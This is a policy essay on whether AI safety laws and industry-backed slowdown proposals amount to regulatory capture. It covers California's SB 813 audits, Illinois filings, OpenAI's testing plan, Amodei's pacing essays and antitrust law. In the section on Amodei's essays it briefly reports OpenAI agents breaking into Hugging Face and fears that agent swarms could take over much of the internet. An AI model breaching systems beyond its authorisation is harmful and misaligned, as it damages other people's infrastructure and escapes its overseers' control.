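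SB 813 gives AI companies a role in setting California's criteria for auditors. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety. It consults start-ups, among others, only "as appropriate". An earlier version would have had a new state commission write standards for the audits themselves, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. The final law requires less, but whoever decides what makes an auditor competent has considerable influence over what auditors look for.

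Including competitors may keep any one company from having the criteria written around its own product, as Bill Gurley thought had happened with electronic medical records. It does not prevent criteria that favor traits the large companies share. For instance, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their best models on computers they control, so they can monitor how people use them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a developer of open-weight models often cannot monitor use or guarantee that others will leave its safeguards in place. A standard that required developers to monitor users would seem reasonable to engineers from those three companies, but most open-weight models would fail it.

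Khan expects influence over the measurements to matter more in the long run than influence over the statute. "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime," she writes. She accepts that agencies need the companies' expertise, but she wants the methods published and validated by outsiders, and a public body to decide the final wording.

Incumbents could use this influence to ask for tests so easy that everybody passes, or for tests that suit their own way of working. Easy tests seem more likely, since most of their lobbying has been for lighter duties. But this influence is still the most serious objection to monitoring, because an engineer on a working group can unintentionally create a barrier by recommending what their own company does.

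### From reporting to licensing

A critic may accept that a reporting duty is harmless but still fear that it makes it easier to require government approval later. Once a law has defined a frontier model, chosen an agency and given it a list of the companies, a legislature need only add the approval requirement.

Illinois has a filing rule worded much like a licensing requirement. From 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the agency has no stated power to reject it on safety grounds. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. But legislators could turn the rule into a licensing law by changing "filed with" to "approved by".

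The compute threshold shows how easily parts of one kind of law can move to another. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations in July 2023, in a paper that discussed licensing. Three months later, Biden used the same figure as a threshold for reporting, and it now appears in the state laws and in the FRONTIER Act.

So far, reporting has not led to licensing. Trump revoked Biden's order after 15 months. California passed SB 53 after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases. The critics' best evidence is that Illinois added audits less than ten months after California required disclosure, but audits are still a form of monitoring.

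Not all incumbents have welcomed the trend either. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI that states should keep to safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and warned of "policy creep" beyond them. He said that differing state laws would take resources especially from start-ups, although the laws he praised require almost nothing of most start-ups. His warning makes more sense as a defence of OpenAI's own interests, and a company that planned to turn reporting into a licence for itself would have no reason to issue it.

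Incident reports might also persuade legislators that licensing is necessary. The reporting duty would then have led to licensing by producing evidence, which is a good reason to change a law. The change would be capture only if companies had distorted the evidence or the new law did the public more harm than good.

### Private auditors as regulators

Sarah Myers West feared that a company would meet a superficial requirement and then escape liability for the harm its products caused. Dean Ball, then a fellow at several policy organizations, openly proposed this kind of exchange, though with a more demanding requirement. The government would authorize private bodies to certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over what users did with their models.

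Ball doubted that a central regulator could keep up with the technology, so he wanted several certifiers to compete on cost and method. A newcomer could then look for a certifier whose methods suited a small company, but an incumbent could also look for a lenient one. Ball included safeguards against a "race to the bottom", and the government would oversee the certifiers, so the scheme would depend on officials noticing when a certifier had become too friendly with its clients.

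Legal protection for certified companies could itself become a barrier to entry. An uncertified start-up would face lawsuits that its certified competitors could avoid, and customers might take the missing certificate as a sign of danger. A voluntary scheme can be hard to refuse once the largest companies have joined.

California nearly adopted something similar. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version of the bill in which the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, one of Ball's organizations, as the bill's source.

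Legislators removed the presumption from SB 813. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. Illinois also keeps existing remedies, although it does not let injured people sue over violations of the act itself. Disclosure may even help injured people, since a company that ignored its own published framework will find it harder to claim that it was careful. The fear that disclosure will replace liability therefore fits the early version of SB 813 well, but not the laws that California and Illinois passed.

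### A mandatory test that cannot block a release

The proposal Khan criticized, which has the same title as her critique, is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Dated 2 June, it asks Congress to make developers of the most capable models submit them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, before public release. The centre would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. It could not approve or block the release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

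This is a monitoring measure with a compulsory wait, unlike the state laws, which let a developer publish its report on the day of release. OpenAI does not say how long the wait should be. If the deadline were 60 days, a start-up with a year's cash would use about a sixth of it, while an incumbent kept selling its older models. But the start-up would know in advance when the wait would end, and a busy agency could not create the long queue that David Sacks predicts.

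For that reason Khan considers the deadline the plan's main weakness. The test constrains developers least when the centre is short of staff, so a company could escape scrutiny by releasing a model while the centre was overloaded, or by lobbying against its budget. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would be safer, though each extension would hurt a start-up more than an incumbent.

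OpenAI wants federal agencies to ban frontier systems from their computers unless the systems have undergone a "recognized safety evaluation". A start-up whose model the centre had no time to test could still sell it to the public, but perhaps not to the government, which might already be using OpenAI's. Congress could limit this advantage by guaranteeing newcomers a test within a fixed time, or by accepting evaluations from several independent organizations.

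The plan's treatment of state law gives more support to the charge of capture by weak rules. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a federal framework is "in place". The compulsory tests would begin only when the centre had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI gives no date for that. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before the federal tests were ready. OpenAI would then be free of Illinois's audits without yet having to submit a model to anyone. Congress could prevent this by leaving the state laws in force until the tests begin.

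## Whether the charge fits agreed slowdowns and a single development project

OpenAI's mandatory test would delay each new model by a fixed time. In 2026 the heads of the leading companies also began to ask for slower development across the whole frontier. If they set the pace together, it would be a centralizing measure, and critics could call it a cartel because competitors would be agreeing to produce less.

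### What a slowdown has in common with a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit output so that prices stay high. Each member can earn more by secretly selling extra while the others hold back, so a cartel needs some way to catch cheats. George Stigler, whose article on regulation started the debate about capture, focused on this problem in a 1964 paper on oligopoly. Outsiders can also expand and take the members' customers. A cartel therefore gains if a law binds everyone to the limit.

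Dario Amodei's plan has similar features. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked companies in democratic countries to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He called evaluators inside each company the key to verifying such commitments. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he preferred regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He also wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a benefit that would also appeal to members of a cartel.

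But a sincere agreement would need the same features. Countries in a fishing treaty limit their catch, inspect boats and try to bind countries that haven't signed. The treaty may raise the price of fish and still leave the public better off, because without it there would soon be no fish. The resemblance to a cartel is therefore weak evidence about anyone's motives or whether the public would lose.

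A slowdown would also limit new capabilities rather than sales. Anthropic could still sell as much access to Claude as its computers allowed, and rivals could still undercut its prices. Customers would lose mainly by waiting longer for better models. The companies might spend less on training. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argued that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If the companies kept the savings, their investors could gain even if the slowdown made nobody safer.

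### What antitrust law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements, but treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. According to an article in Lawfare, a coordinated pause would be one of these if a court considered it a restriction of output.

A safety motive would probably not protect an agreed slowdown from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was too dangerous, and said that an industry with such an argument should take it to Congress. An earlier case shows why judges are wary. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme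 on pollution controls to delay their introduction. The companies settled without admitting the accusation.

The companies' legal risk would depend on the scheme's design. Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. The other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Such a scheme is harder to defend in court if it commits the companies more firmly to pausing.

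Companies already have three other lawful options. Any company may slow down alone. Companies may also lobby Congress together for a law that slows them all, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. Finally, they may do some safety work together. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says they have more room for this than the debate suggests. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* is more cautious and finds that existing law, including the statute on joint research, offers only partial protection. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that fear of an investigation may deter companies even from cooperation that plainly helps the public, such as testing models together.

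Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety without being accused of collusion. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have asked whether the waiver would strengthen the largest companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse". The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes the demand "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

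Whether the charge fits depends on what the waiver covers. If it covered only shared tests and incident reports, it would mostly reassure the companies' lawyers. If it let Anthropic and OpenAI agree on when to train their next models, it would permit the kind of conduct the Sherman Act is meant to prevent, and the capture charge would be strong. Congress could require officials to attend the meetings, publish the agreement and set an end date. But if officials have to approve the pace anyway, Congress could have them set it by regulation, and the companies would need no waiver.

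*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that an unlawful agreement already exists. They rely on the companies' public statements, but executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to act on it. Google's later conduct also fits badly with the claim, since it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

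### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

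His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators. Second, companies and democratic governments would coordinate on safety standards and pace. Third, the United States would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He did not propose to halt training.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from coordination to legislation. He published it on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes its five principles at length:

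- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government would block the training or use of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

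The first and third are monitoring measures. The last is a permission measure, and it applies at an earlier stage than Anthropic's June framework, which would have let an agency stop releases. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown, doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so young. He still prefers such judgements to the companies' own.

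According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, and the essay gives no figures for the capability thresholds. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that the incumbents would write rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" and shut others out. A rule that binds only the incumbents cannot keep a small company out of the market, but it could stop one from becoming a frontier company later.

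The waiting period might weaken the leader, depending on what "more capable" means. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of Google. If a model has to wait only when it is better than every existing model, Anthropic waits and Google does not. Anthropic could lose up to three months of its lead during a 90-day wait, though probably less, because its researchers could keep using the previous model. If a model has to wait whenever it is much better than its own developer's last one, both companies wait and Anthropic keeps its lead. An incumbent in first place should prefer the second rule. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, but it applies to models that "advance the frontier", so it looks more like the first rule.

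A capability limit would have a mixed effect. The leader would have to stop at the limit while others caught up, but no company that had reached the limit would need to fear being overtaken.

Amodei opposes broad preemption and a shield from lawsuits, which also counts against the comparison, since a cartel would want both. But his wording allows some preemption. He wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Anthropic's leaked draft bill had also included limits on state law.

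Critics have read the timing of the essays in opposite ways. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In December OhmyNews, in *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, found it suspicious that Anthropic wanted everyone to slow down just as Google's Gemini 4 was catching up. A company can have selfish reasons to want a slowdown both when it is ahead and when it is losing its lead, so its position in the race is weak evidence of its motive. Karpf mainly asked whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei answers in the second essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

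### OpenAI's response

OpenAI had seemed less supportive of the idea in June, when it wrote in a report that decisions about the pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The next day Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. By late July OpenAI had helped to word a petition for an international system to slow AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition.

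Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared. The next day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start. That weakens the case for an exemption, since OpenAI would be one of its main beneficiaries and said it could start without one.

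Around the time of Amodei's second essay, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time as a measure of its progress, and suggested that the figure could help pace frontier AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A regulator or a cartel that wanted to limit the rate of progress would need some such measure. But perplexity is a rough guide to danger, because two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they do when they control a computer.

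### Whether the leaders could slow down alone

In reply to the September essay, David Sacks said that companies that want to slow down don't need Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He is right as a matter of law, and a company that asks for an exemption before doing anything invites the suspicion that it wants the exemption more than the slowdown.

The companies answer that none of them can risk slowing down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two rival companies each score the possible outcomes out of ten. Racing while the other slows down scores 10, both slowing scores 8, both racing scores 4, and slowing alone scores 1. Each company scores higher by racing, whether the other slows down (10 against 8) or races (4 against 1).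 Both therefore race and get 4, although both would prefer 8. The experts Fortune (2026) consulted said this is why the companies want the government to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

The same numbers could apply to two oil producers tempted to break a cartel. But motorists lose when the producers cooperate, whereas the public may gain if AI companies do.

The dilemma does not make every delay impossible. A company with a lead can spend some of it, and three delays in 2026 show roughly what that costs:

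| Company | What it delayed | Length | Known or claimed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | "A significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Amodei |
| OpenAI | Training of GPT-6 Astra | A little over two weeks | No figure, and OpenAI released the model afterwards |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | "Very substantial", according to Amodei |

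Investors did not seem to mind the last of these. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much the essay contributed. Anthropic had also told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, so part of the news was already known.

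Tech Trenches also objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic will decide for itself when its safety work is good enough. The October disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But outsiders could not see the delayed work, and Anthropic kept releasing models that autumn.

The delay may also have added very little safety. Lifland's group, which models how fast AI will take over AI research, estimates that a six-week delay in initial training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if other research continued, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. These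 figures are very uncertain, and they come from people who want much more drastic measures. If they are roughly right, the delays a company can sustain alone are probably much shorter than those that would make a difference.

Sacks is therefore right that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down by some weeks without help, and they have done so. He is probably wrong if he thinks either could slow down alone by a year. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stopped for a year would fall behind. This is a better argument for a law that binds all of them than for a waiver, since a private agreement would not bind a company that refused to join.

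Such a law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. He would restrict their access to American chips and data centres. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may still be a good place to start.

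Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how serious the danger is. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes Sacks in May 2025 calling loss of control a legitimate worry, but one "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". The breach of Hugging Face, over a year later, is some evidence, though of a much smaller danger than the one Amodei fears.

### Sacks on small custom models

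Sacks answered the second essay the day it appeared with a more specific charge, that Anthropic's lobbyists were asking Congress to regulate models above 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times that threshold. OhmyNews quotes him as saying that a start-up or other business that fine-tuned an open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". He concluded, "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious".

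If the law worked that way, the burden would be severe. A hospital group might spend $1 million adapting an open model to read its records. If a compliance programme then cost $2 million a year, the group would probably give up and buy a service from Anthropic or OpenAI.

But Anthropic's published framework covers only developers that also exceed a revenue or spending threshold, so the hospital group and almost every start-up would be exempt, whatever model they started with. Sacks leaves out this second condition when he says "presumably". His point has some merit for a large company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research but adapts open models instead of training its own.

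Sacks was describing what the lobbyists wanted, though, and a draft bill can differ from a published framework. The text of the request would settle whether Anthropic asked Congress for the 10^25 threshold without the financial one. If it did, that would be much better evidence of an attempt to build an entry barrier than anything in his 2025 accusation.

He could also fairly ask why Anthropic wants a threshold of 10^25 when the state laws and the FRONTIER Act use 10^26. A lower threshold will stay useful for longer as developers learn to do more with less computing. With the financial condition in place, it would mainly add rich companies that have smaller models and compete with Anthropic, not small companies.

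### Andreessen's account of Biden's officials

Marc Andreessen has described a government plan to limit the number of AI developers. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss on her podcast that Biden administration officials had advised him in May not to fund AI start-ups. In his account, they expected two or three large companies to work closely with the government, which would protect them from competition and control what they did. That arrangement was close to the cartel he had predicted in 2023.

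He did not name the officials and said he was paraphrasing, so his account is hard to check. He also had a stake in the matter as an investor in start-ups. The administration's public record is evidence against his account. Biden's 2023 order encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to protect competition in AI, and the commission opened an inquiry in January 2024 into large technology companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. That July, two months after the meetings, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being.

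Some officials may still have said what Andreessen remembers. If they did, that would be good evidence that they were willing to accept a concentrated industry. It would be evidence of capture only if the companies had persuaded them, and Andreessen describes what officials told him, not what OpenAI or Google had asked for.

### One project instead of several companies

Some proposals would go further and leave a single developer at the frontier. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that alone could build the most advanced AI, while its member governments banned such work everywhere else. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. They also use the name for a public laboratory with enough computing power to work alongside the companies, which many European researchers want and which would add a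 developer.

An exclusive project would concentrate development more than any licence or waiver, but OpenAI and Anthropic would lose the business that gives them most of their value. They would have good reason to fight it, unless the governments hired one of them to run it. That company would then have a monopoly protected by law. If it had won the contract by lobbying, at the public's expense, its competitors would be right to call the result capture. Whether the charge fits therefore depends largely on who would own the project, who could use its models and who would keep the profits.

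There would be strong reasons to object to a single project even if no company gained from it. The project might make a mistake that no rival could notice, and whoever controlled it could become more powerful than any company is now, as Jeremy Howard feared would happen under licensing. These are objections to concentration, which capture does not require, since companies could weaken a reporting law for their own benefit without removing any competitors.
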